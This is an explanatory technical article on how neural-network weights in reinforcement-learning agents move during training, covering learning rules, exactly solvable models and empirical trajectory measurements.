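# How the parameters of reinforcement-learning agents change during training

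## What it means for an agent's weights to change during training

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a maze on a grid, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A small maze agent has a few thousand of them, and a large game player has many millions. The weights are random at the start of training, and the agent performs poorly. Training changes the weights but not the formula, and by the end the agent performs well.

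Researchers have measured the path that weights take during training mostly in conventional agents. Here, "conventional" means that the agent starts from random weights and learns by a standard RL algorithm, with no earlier training on text.

### The training loop

At each time step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. This goes on until the episode ends, for instance when the game is over. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole episode, with later rewards counting a little less than early ones. The quantity it maximizes is the expected return:

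$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of a maze. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that reward is worth 0.86 if the agent takes fifteen steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes seventeen, so the shorter route has a slightly higher value.

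Periodically, the learning algorithm uses the experience gathered so far to estimate how a small change to each weight would affect the training objective. The list of these estimates is the gradient. The algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that should improve the objective, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate, written $\eta$. The agent resumes acting with the new weights, which slightly change its behaviour. A training run repeats this loop thousands to millions of times.

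### Two networks and two learning rules

A policy network, or actor, turns an observation into an action or into a probability for each action. If $\theta$ stands for all its weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The basic rule for training it is the policy gradient, and the oldest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, applies it after each episode of $T$ steps:

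$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1} G_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

The term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more probable in that state, and the return $G_k$ scales it. The update strongly raises the probability of an action followed by a high return and lowers the probability of one followed by a negative return. The formula includes only the return that followed the agent's action, not the correct action, so the estimate is very noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a prediction of the return from $G_k$. The difference estimates the advantage, so the update raises an action's probability only if the action did better than expected.

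That prediction comes from a second network, the value network or critic, which estimates future reward from a state, or from a state and an action. Its usual training rule is temporal-difference (TD) learning. With $w$ for the critic's weights and $V_w(s)$ for its prediction:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \left[ r_t + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1}) - V_w(s_t) \right] \nabla_w V_w(s_t)$$

The bracket holds the TD error, the gap between a target, $r_t + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1})$, and the current prediction. The target is one real reward plus the network's own discounted prediction for the next state, and training towards such a target is called bootstrapping. In a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the exit, bootstrapping spreads the effect of the reward back one cell per pass. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 1, the first success sets the last cell's value to 1. The next pass sets the middle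 cell's value to 0.9, and the pass after that sets the first cell's value to 0.81.

Bootstrapping greatly reduces the experience an agent needs, but it changes how the weights move. In most of machine learning, each update moves the weights in a direction that reduces a fixed measure of error. The TD rule does not, because, as *Reinforcement Learning* points out, it is not the gradient of any objective. In a classic counterexample due to Baird, with seven states, eight weights and no reward, setting all the weights to zero gives the right answer. Yet TD learning makes the weights grow without limit when the data come from a behaviour other than the one being evaluated.

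### Four algorithms and an optimizer

Most of the measurements on conventional agents come from four algorithms.

DQN (deep Q-network) trains a single value network that scores every available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest score. The network learns from a replay buffer, which stores past experience. A frozen older copy of the network computes the training targets, because otherwise each update would also change the targets, a problem *Reinforcement Learning* describes as "chasing its own tail".

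PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an actor and a critic on experience from the current policy and makes several updates on each batch before discarding it. It clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one to a narrow band around 1, so that changing the policy further on the same batch doesn't improve the objective.

SAC (soft actor-critic) also has an actor and a critic, but it learns from a replay buffer, and its targets include a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024), a study of PPO and SAC on twelve simulated control tasks, describes how SAC's actor moves towards a distribution in which an action's probability grows exponentially with the critic's score.

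In TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), the actor outputs one specific action, such as a set of joint torques, and the algorithm adds noise to it for exploration. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions in the training target to reduce overestimates. It updates the actor less often than the critics.

These algorithms supply gradients. An optimizer, usually Adam in deep RL, turns the gradients into weight changes. For every weight, Adam keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. A weight whose gradient stays at 0.001 therefore moves about as far per update as one whose gradient stays at 10, while a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight with a steady gradient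 moves about 3 units in 10,000 updates, even if the gradient is small. The distance a weight moves therefore depends mainly on the learning rate, the number of updates and how consistently the gradient keeps the same sign. This makes it hard to compare distances between two agents unless they were trained with the same learning rate and number of updates.

### Moving data and moving targets

In supervised learning, a network trains on examples such as labeled photographs, which don't change as the network improves. In reinforcement learning, both the inputs and the targets the network is trained to match change as the agent improves. This drift is called non-stationarity. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024), a survey of some fifty methods, divides it into two kinds.

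Input non-stationarity is a change in the observations. An agent that learns to open a door starts to see rooms that were never in its training data, and stops seeing the corner where it used to get stuck. Target non-stationarity is a change in the right answer for the same observation. The room before the door looks the same, but its value is higher because the agent will now do better from there on. Bootstrapping adds to this, since each update to the critic alters the targets for the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) calls bootstrapping with a moving network "the central difficulty" of DQN. Both kinds of non-stationarity can occur even if the environment's rules stay fixed throughout training. A replay buffer slows the drift of the inputs by keeping old experience in the mix, and a frozen target network slows the drift of the targets, but neither stops it.

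A change in the direction of an agent's weights during training is hard to interpret because it has more than one possible cause. The network may have corrected a mistake, or the target it was fitting may have changed. Klein and colleagues find overwhelming evidence that non-stationarity also contributes to loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to fit new targets, though they say the mechanism remains unclear.

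### Reading a weight trajectory

A network's weights can be written as one long list, and training produces a sequence of such lists, $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$, called the weight trajectory. Researchers don't store the whole trajectory for a run of a million updates. They save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and work from those. The interval should be stated in a definite unit, such as updates or steps of experience, because algorithms differ in how many updates they make per step. Klein and colleagues give one update per four steps for the original DQN and one per step for SAC.

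A network with three weights and three checkpoints is enough to show the basic measures.

| Checkpoint | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.300 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.748 |
| End | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.755 |

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is their distance from zero. It more than doubles in the first half of this run and then barely changes, although the steps from start to middle and from middle to end both have length $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. The norm barely changes in the second half because the weights move around zero, staying at nearly the same distance from it.

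Displacement is the straight-line distance from the start. At the end it is 0.6, all of it due to weight A. Path length is the sum of the step lengths, here 1.0. It is larger than the displacement because weight B rose by 0.4 and then fell back. A single weight's detour ratio is the distance it travelled divided by the distance between its first and last values. The ratio is 1 for weight A and has no finite value for weight B, which ended where it began. Measured path length also depends on how often the weights are saved. With only the first and last checkpoints, the measured path would be 0.6, and the network would appear to have moved in a straight line.

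An agent can have millions of weights, too many to inspect one by one, so the standard tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table of numbers into directions and ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* cites work by Tang and colleagues (2023) that applied SVD to the way policy weights evolve over time. The result depends on whether the table's rows are displacements from the start or separate steps. Suppose weights A, B and C change by (0.3, 0.4, 0) and then by (0.3, −0.4, 0). The displacements from the start are (0.3, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0), and their top direction lies mostly along weight A and accounts for 81% of the total squared movement. If the rows are the steps, the top direction is weight B alone, with 64%. Weight C never moves, so it contributes to neither result. Using displacements gives more emphasis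 to where the network ended up, while using steps emphasises what moved most along the way.

### Different weights, same function

All of these measures are distances between lists of numbers, but an agent's behavior depends on the function those numbers define. The weights can move a long way without changing that function at all. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input, and ordinary networks have many such symmetries.

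The simplest way to change the weights without changing the network's function is permutation. The units in a hidden layer have no natural order, so swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the output. Suppose one unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and its neighbour has −1 and 1. Swapping them moves the weights from (2, 3, −1, 1) to (−1, 1, 2, 3), a Euclidean distance of 5.1. A layer of 64 units can be ordered in about $10^{89}$ ways.

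Weights can be rescaled without changing a network's output if its units are ReLUs, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to the weighted input) by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, a unit with incoming weight 2, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3 turns an input of 1 into $3 \times (2 + 1) = 9$. Doubling the incoming weight and bias and halving the outgoing weight gives $1.5 \times (4 + 2) = 9$. The weights have moved by 2.7 and their norm has risen from 3.7 to 4.7, but the unit's contribution is unchanged.

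*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys other symmetries, two of which matter here. A policy with discrete actions usually ends in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, and adding the same numbers to the weights of every action leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind language models, any invertible matrix can transform one set of weights without changing the output, as long as a second set compensates.

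The distance between two agents' weights can overstate how differently they behave, because reordering a network's units or rescaling certain weights can leave its output unchanged. The problem is severe for agents that started from different random weights, which may behave identically even though their weights are far apart. It is milder within one run, because training changes the weights in small steps and is unlikely to turn a network into a reordered copy of itself. A plain gradient step also has no component along a rescaling direction, since moving in that direction does not change the output. But Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its steps can have such a component, and some of the movement in a real run may have no effect on the output.

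The same distance between weights can also mean very different changes in behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with the bell curves from which many robot policies draw their actions. Shifting the centre of the curve by 0.1 noticeably changes how the agent acts if the curve's spread is 0.1, but the change is barely noticeable if the spread is 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is 0.5 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. A weight distance is therefore much easier to interpret alongside a measure of changed behaviour.

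### Why a baseline is wanted

In August 2022 Baker, CatGoddess and Mayer, in *How (not) to choose a research project*, observed that further training with RL seems to make language models more agentic, and proposed to study agency by looking at how that training changes the weights. Lucius Bushnaq objected in a comment that the changes could equally reflect new capabilities, new goals or random perturbation, and that nobody had the tools to tell these apart. This is still a problem. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports that RL changes only 5% to 30% of a language model's weights, but the same pattern appeared under all seven algorithms tested, which suggests that it may come from the training method rather than from agency. Changes in behaviour are also hard to interpret. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes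 that when a new behaviour appears after RL, it is usually unclear whether the original model lacked it or merely showed it rarely, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* finds no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. An agency-related weight change therefore has to meet two conditions: it accompanies goal-directed behaviour, and RL training in general does not explain it. If weights grow, drift or change mainly along a few directions in any network trained with RL, those changes fail the second condition, however the model's behaviour has changed. Checking the second condition requires a record of how weights change in ordinary training, and one of the controls Bushnaq suggested was to look at normal RL agents during normal RL training.

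## How the learning rules move parameters in cases that can be solved exactly

In some small problems, unlike in large networks, the equations of learning can be solved by hand, and the exact solutions give the whole weight trajectory. They are a useful baseline because everything in them comes from the learning rule and the task. The usual method treats training as continuous. If the learning rate $\eta$ is small, $n$ updates resemble a smooth movement lasting $t = \eta n$, which a differential equation can describe.

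### A choice between two actions

Consider an agent that makes a single choice per episode, a setting called a bandit problem. Action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays 0. The agent has one weight for each action, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. These weights are the softmax scores, or logits. Only their difference $z = \theta_1 - \theta_2$ affects behaviour, and the probability of the better action is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

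Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for each logit as the action's probability times its advantage. Here the average reward is $p$, so the gradient is $p(1-p)$ for action 1 and $-p(1-p)$ for action 2. One logit rises as fast as the other falls, and

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2p(1-p) = \frac{1}{1 + \cosh z}$$

Integrating from $z = 0$, where the agent picks both actions equally often, gives $t = z + \sinh z$.

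| Probability of the better action | Logit difference $z$ | Time from $p = 0.5$ | Time from $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 54.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 60.7 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 54.1 | 108.2 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 506.4 | 560.5 |

For large $z$, the solution is close to $z = \log(2t)$. The logits keep growing long after the agent's behaviour has settled, because a softmax reaches a probability of 1 only when $z$ is infinite. This kind of growth can therefore occur without any new behaviour, although weights in deep agents also grow for other reasons.

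The last column shows a plateau. An agent that starts at $p = 0.01$ takes 54 units of time to reach $p = 0.5$, then less than 7 more to reach $p = 0.9$. At the start, $z$ moves 25 times more slowly than at $p = 0.5$ because the agent almost never tries the rewarded action. The weight norm is a misleading measure of progress here. If the logits start at −2.3 and 2.3, the norm falls from 3.25 at $p = 0.01$ to zero at $p = 0.5$, then climbs back to 3.25 at $p = 0.99$, where the policy is far better.

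A real agent has to estimate the gradient by trying actions. In the algorithm that *Small steps no more* (2025) analyses, an action with no reward does not change the weights, while a success raises $z$ by $2\eta(1-p)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.01$, $z$ rises by about 0.2 once in a hundred episodes on average. At $p = 0.99$, it rises by 0.002 in nearly every episode. The average speed is the same, but checkpoints from the two phases would look very different.

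### More actions and more states

Mei and colleagues proved that the slow finish is general. With exact gradients, the shortfall in reward after $n$ updates is at most a constant divided by $n$, and eventually at least a smaller constant divided by $n$. For the two-action problem with $\eta = 0.4$ and an even start, their upper bound is $20/n$ and their lower bound is $0.17/n$. The exact shortfall is about $1.25/n$.

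With a third action, the weights can move towards the second-best action before they move towards the best. Mei and colleagues gave three actions rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and started two runs with a probability of 0.94 on the worst action. In one run the best action had probability 0.05 and the second-best 0.01, and the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. Swapping those two small probabilities made the policy drift towards the second-best action, and it took more than 7,000 updates to move away. In this slower run, the second-best action's logit starts out rising more than four times as fast as the best action's, because the agent tries it more often. Once the second-best action dominates, the average reward is near 0.9, so the best action's advantage is only about 0.1. Its logit then rises slowly, because the gradient multiplies that advantage by the action's tiny probability.

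Convergence can be far slower in problems with many states. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed tasks in which, even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy, the number of updates needed to converge grows as the number of states raised to a power exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$. The overview *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the delay to the same cause as the plateau above, an optimal action with a probability close to zero.

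Later results on sampled gradients are more encouraging. *Small steps no more* proves that, in a bandit problem where no two actions have the same average reward, the algorithm almost surely converges to the best action at any constant learning rate. Even if the agent keeps drawing the same action, that action's probability approaches 1 no faster than $1/t$, which is slow enough that the agent eventually draws others. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee, under conditions on the features, to bandit policies whose actions share weights, though neither guarantee rules out very slow convergence.

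An entropy bonus, like SAC's bonus for random choices, stops the endless growth. With a bonus of strength $\tau$, the two-action equation becomes

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2p(1-p)(1 - \tau z)$$

and $z$ settles at $1/\tau$. For $\tau = 0.2$ that is 5, or a probability of 0.993. Mei and colleagues proved that the remaining error then shrinks exponentially, and *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) proves a similar result for policies that are not simple tables. Exponential convergence need not be quick, however. In this example the last part of the approach has a time constant of about 376 units.

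Most of these calculations ignore weight sharing. In a deep policy, a network outputs the logits, so an update made in one state changes the probabilities in others. The calculations also assume plain gradient steps. Adam's steps barely shrink as the gradient shrinks, so with exact gradients it would keep $z$ growing at a roughly steady rate well past the point where growth under plain gradient ascent becomes logarithmic.

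### Movement towards a small target

Robots choose from a continuous range of actions, and rewards may be available only in a small part of that range. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved a model of this situation. An agent makes a series of movements and receives a high reward only if it finishes close to a target. Let $E$ be the squared distance between its average endpoint and the target, measured in units of the effective target size, which depends on the width of the rewarded region and on the exploration noise. If effort costs are negligible,

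$$\frac{dE}{dt} \propto -E\,e^{-E/2}$$

Close to the target, the exponential factor is near 1 and the error decays quickly. Far away, the factor is so small that learning almost stops. By this equation, an agent that starts four target sizes away takes about 46 times as long to come within a tenth of a target size as one that starts two away, and an agent that starts six away takes about 400,000 times as long. The time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but not with the number of movements per episode.

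Once the agent can hit the target, its parameters change quickly in some directions and slowly in others. The combination of parameters that sets the endpoint converges first. Combinations that change only the route don't affect whether the agent hits the target, so only the small effort penalty changes them, and the agent straightens its path later. The weights therefore keep changing while the success rate stays flat, in this case because the agent is becoming more efficient.

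In another case of the model, weights first move away from their final values. Suppose the target's position depends on a signal that varies between episodes. If the agent's average aim is far off, the weights that respond to the signal become less accurate for a while. The errors spread the agent's endpoints more widely, so it hits the target more often, and the hits then correct the average aim. Learning time grows polynomially with the starting distance instead of exponentially. Early movement away from the final values can therefore be part of successful learning, and it raises the detour ratio.

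Vastola and Rajan list the simplifications: a linear policy, separate parameters for each time step, and actions that do not affect the agent's later observations. The basic model also fixes the amount of exploration noise, whereas many deep agents learn it.

### Value learning with fixed features

The critic's learning rule has an exact solution if the value prediction is linear, $V(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a fixed list of numbers, called features, describing the state. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, separate the TD update into a part that depends on the weights and a part that does not. On average the weights follow

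$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = b - A\theta, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s)\left(\phi(s) - \gamma\phi(s')\right)^\top\right], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\left[r\,\phi(s)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state after $s$. The weights stop moving at $\theta^* = A^{-1}b$. Along an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the distance to $\theta^*$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The formula for $A$ shows which directions are fast: those whose features are large, occur often, and change between one state and the next. Directions are slow if the features are small or rare, or if they hardly change from step to step, because then $\phi(s)$ and $\gamma\phi(s')$ nearly cancel.

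In an example with two states and one weight per state, the agent lands in either state with equal probability at every step. State 1 gives a reward of 1, state 2 gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the correct values are 50.5 and 49.5. The difference between the two weights has eigenvalue 0.5, while their average has eigenvalue 0.005. Starting from zero, the predictions after 10 units of time are about 2.9 and 1.9. By then the critic has learned over 99% of the difference between the states but less than 5% of their average value. The average takes about 920 units to reach 99% of its correct value, so nearly all the movement in weight space happens after the difference has been learned.

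The weights converge if the data are on-policy, meaning that they come from the policy the critic is evaluating. Suppose the current predictions are off by $v(s)$. The average update reduces the squared distance to $\theta^*$ at a rate proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[v(s)^2\right] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s)\,v(s')\right]$$

In a long on-policy run, $s$ and $s'$ have the same distribution, because every state the agent enters is also a state it leaves. The second average therefore cannot exceed the first. With $\gamma < 1$ the expression is then positive, so on average linear on-policy TD never moves away from its endpoint.

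Individual updates are noisy, however. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023) found in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* that learning from a sample of episodes produces plateaus in the value error that the average equation lacks, and that lowering the learning rate over time can help. The linear theory also holds the features and policy fixed. In a deep agent, the hidden layers change $\phi$ and the improving policy changes the distribution of states, so $A$, $b$ and the endpoint all move during training.

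### Divergence on data from another policy

The convergence argument fails if the data come from a different policy. In an example that Sutton and colleagues take from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, one state has feature 1 and the next has feature 2, so a single weight $\theta$ gives them values $\theta$ and $2\theta$. All rewards are zero and the correct weight is zero. If the critic trains only on the step from the first state to the second, each update is

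$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta(2\gamma\theta - \theta) = \left[1 + \eta(2\gamma - 1)\right]\theta$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, every update multiplies the weight by 1.098, so after 100 updates it is about 11,500 times as large. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because the target is always nearly twice the prediction and raising the prediction also raises the target.

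On-policy data prevent this because an agent that enters the second state must also leave it, and the update there pulls the overestimate down. Sutton and colleagues give a version in which the second state leads back to itself under the policy the critic evaluates, but the data contain both states equally often. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an update from the first state raises $\theta$ twice as much as one from the second lowers it, so the weight still diverges. It would shrink if more than two-thirds of the updates came from the second state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that threshold rises to 96%. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that off-policy TD with linear features remains stable when the data are close enough to on-policy. In this example, how close they must be depends heavily on the discount.

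DQN, SAC and TD3 all learn from old experience, so they face this risk. DQN's frozen target network does not remove the risk. If the copy holds the weight $\bar\theta$ while the critic trains on the first state alone, $\theta$ approaches $1.98\,\bar\theta$. Refreshing the copy every 100 updates would nearly double the weight each time. This is much slower than an 11,500-fold increase, but the weight still grows without limit. The example is deliberately extreme, with one weight and no correcting data, but it shows that a critic weight can grow because of feedback between predictions rather than anything the agent has learned about rewards.

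### Networks whose weights barely move

A neural network can behave almost like the linear model. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) describes a regime in which a network acts like its linear approximation around the initial weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta - \theta_0)$$

In this lazy regime, the initial gradients serve as fixed features, and the weights need to move very little. One reason is that when the output is multiplied by a large constant, a small change in the weights changes the output a lot. For example, the one-weight model $f = c(w^2 - 1)$ starts at $w = 1$ with output 0 and has to reach an output of 1. If $c = 1$, the weight must rise to 1.41, and the model's slope with respect to $w$ changes by 41%. If $c = 100$, the weight only has to rise to 1.005, and the slope changes by 0.5%.

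Width has a similar effect. In a common set-up, the output is a sum over $n$ hidden units divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If each of a million units changes its weight by 0.001, and all the changes push the output the same way, the output changes by about 1, while a weight of size about 1 changes by only 0.1%. Small relative weight changes can therefore produce large changes in behaviour.

The alternative is the rich, or feature-learning, regime, in which training changes what the hidden units respond to. According to *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), the initial weight norm, the learning rate and the output weights influence which regime a network is in, and feature learning varies in more ways than the two labels describe.

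In the rich regime, even a simple network can learn in stages. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. In supervised learning, with suitable starting weights and inputs, these networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. For two equal weights in sequence, their product $a$ follows $da/dt = 2a(s - a)$, where $s$ is the correct strength of the pattern. Starting from $a = 0.001$, a pattern with $s = 1$ is half learned after 3.5 units of time, while one with $s = 0.1$ takes 23. A lazy model does not have this slow start, because its gradients do not depend on how far the weights have moved.

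There are RL theories for both regimes. *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (2020) contrasts them for very wide two-layer critics. In the lazy limit, the features stay at their initial values. In the mean-field limit, which treats the hidden units as a distribution that moves during training, TD and Q-learning reach the best features. For agents that act in continuous environments, *From Ticks to Flows* (2026) analyses linearized networks and cites evidence from 2025 that, at very large widths, they perform about as well as ordinary two-layer networks on a simulated running robot. That evidence concerns only performance, so it doesn't show that agents of ordinary width are lazy. For language models, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) proposes lazy training as a hypothesis.

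### The RL perceptron

Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, criticize both wide-network theories because lazy networks don't learn the features that efficient generalization depends on, and the mean-field equations are hard to solve. They instead study a perceptron, here a policy with a single layer of $D$ weights. The agent makes $T$ left-or-right decisions per episode, and a hidden "teacher" vector of weights determines which are correct. In the basic version, the agent receives a reward only if all $T$ decisions are correct.

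When $D$ is large, two numbers describe the whole trajectory. $Q$ is the squared length of the agent's weight vector divided by $D$, and $R$ measures the vector's alignment with the teacher. The agent's behaviour depends only on the vector's direction, and the probability of a correct decision is $P = 1 - \arccos(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho = R/\sqrt{Q}$ is the cosine of the angle between agent and teacher. Simulations with 900 weights closely matched the theory.

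Combining the equations for $Q$ and $R$ in the case without penalties gives

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{\eta(1-\rho^2)P^{T-1}}{\sqrt{2\pi Q}} - \frac{\eta^2\rho P^T}{2TQ}$$

The first term turns the weights towards the teacher. Its factor $P^{T-1}$ produces a plateau because it is small at first. For $T = 12$, a random agent has $P = 0.5$ and the factor is 1/2048. When $P$ reaches 0.9, the factor is about 640 times as large. *Ray Interference* (2019) also finds plateaus near saddle points in bandit problems, and deep agents have plateaus too.

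The second term is the noise that each update adds. In this version $Q$ never decreases, so the weights lengthen throughout training. This growth acts like a falling learning rate, because a longer vector turns less with each update. That slows learning, but the extra length reduces the noise even more. When Patel and colleagues held the length constant, they found that the best strategy was to lower the learning rate explicitly.

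Penalizing failed episodes shortens the initial plateau because the agent then learns from failures as well, but if the penalty is too large, the weights can get stuck in a bad direction. Rewarding the agent even when only some of its decisions are right speeds up early learning but leads to a worse final policy. Patel and colleagues checked this trade-off in a modified version of the video game *Bossfight*, where a one-layer policy had to dodge projectiles. Agents trained with one life learned more slowly than agents trained with four, but eventually outperformed them and put more weight on the pixels that matter for dodging.

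The theory's main omission is that the agent's decisions don't affect what it sees next, so the distribution of its inputs doesn't change as the policy improves. The theory also has no critic and no hidden layer, so it can't describe bootstrapping or changes in hidden features.

### A ReLU policy that controls a moving state

Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, include a hidden layer and let actions affect later states. LQR stands for linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem. The state is a single number $x$ that the controller must keep near zero without using too much force. The policy adds a layer of $m$ ReLU units to a controller that is already stable:

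$$u = K_0 x + \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j \max(0, w_j x)$$

Units with positive $w_j$ respond only to positive states, and units with negative $w_j$ respond only to negative ones. The network's behaviour therefore depends only on the gain $K_1$ that multiplies positive states and the gain $K_2$ that multiplies negative states, however many units it has.

The weights still determine how fast the gains change. To first order, a gradient step changes gain $i$ by

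$$\Delta K_i \approx -\eta\, g_i \sum_{j \in \text{group } i}\left(w_j^2 + v_j^2\right)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the cost with respect to that gain. A unit with $w = 2$ and $v = 1$ contributes 2 to its gain, as does one with $w = 4$ and $v = 0.5$. The first adds 5 to the sum and the second 16.25, so the second learns more than three times as fast although both have the same effect on behaviour. Rescaling a unit therefore changes its future training.

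Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe proved that for wide enough networks with suitable starting weights and small enough steps, with high probability the controller stays stable throughout training and its excess cost shrinks geometrically. The weights also converge, unlike softmax logits, because the best gains are finite. In a simulation at a common learning rate, the networks reduced their excess cost faster than controllers that adjusted the gains directly. Step size may explain much of that advantage, because the sum in the formula above started at about 5 for each gain.

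The proof resembles lazy-training arguments in that it limits how far each unit can move relative to its starting size. It also assumes exact gradients, a one-dimensional state and units without biases. The last two assumptions affect how units can stop learning. If a unit's $w_j$ reaches exactly zero, the unit outputs zero and, under the usual convention for the slope of a ReLU at zero, neither of its weights receives a gradient again. Random starting weights are almost never exactly zero, so an update would have to set $w_j$ to exactly zero for this to happen. A unit whose $w_j$ crosses zero switches from one gain to the other and keeps learning. In the simulation with 500 units, crossings happened only at the first update. With biases, a ReLU unit can also stop learning by becoming inactive on all the states the agent visits, even if none of its weights is zero. This is much more common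 in deep agents.

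## The path from initial to final weights: length, detours and main directions

Exact solutions give smooth weight paths, but the weights of a deep agent move noisily through a space with a hundred thousand dimensions or more. The main measurements of such paths come from Tang, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *The Ladder in Chaos*. They trained TD3 agents in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where each agent controlled a jointed body and observed its positions and speeds directly. They also trained RAD agents on similar tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using only camera images as input. RAD is SAC trained on randomly altered images. They ran each algorithm three times per task. The policy networks had two hidden layers and an output layer, and they left RAD's image-processing layers out of the analysis.

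### How far single weights travel

For a weight $j$ with saved values $\theta_{1,j}, \dots, \theta_{n,j}$, Tang and colleagues calculate the detour ratio by dividing the accumulated change by the final change:

$$\text{accumulated change} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |\theta_{i+1,j} - \theta_{i,j}|, \qquad \text{final change} = |\theta_{n,j} - \theta_{1,j}|$$

The weights moved by very unequal amounts. In the second and output layers, 10% to 40% of them, depending on the task, accumulated very little change, while nearly all first-layer weights moved substantially. Within shorter windows of training the differences were sharper, and some weights did not move at all. Tang and colleagues suggest that this may be lazy training, with many weights receiving insignificant gradients. That explanation fits poorly because in lazy training all the weights move slightly relative to their size, whereas here only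 a minority barely moved. Adam also moves weights with small steady gradients about as far as others, so a weight that barely moves has probably had a gradient of exactly zero for long stretches, which happens if it connects to an inactive ReLU unit. The study did not measure unit activity, so this is a guess.

*The Ladder in Chaos* (2024), a conference version of the study by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, also includes policies trained by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning in which a network copies the actions in a fixed dataset. When these policies were trained with Adam, the distances that weights moved formed roughly a bell curve and were more even than in the RL agents. With plain gradient descent the distances were less even, with many weights hardly moving and a few moving a long way. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to Adam's momentum, but a likelier reason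 seems to be that Adam divides each gradient by its typical size. The RL agents also used Adam, so the optimizer alone can't explain why their weights moved less evenly than those of the cloned policies.

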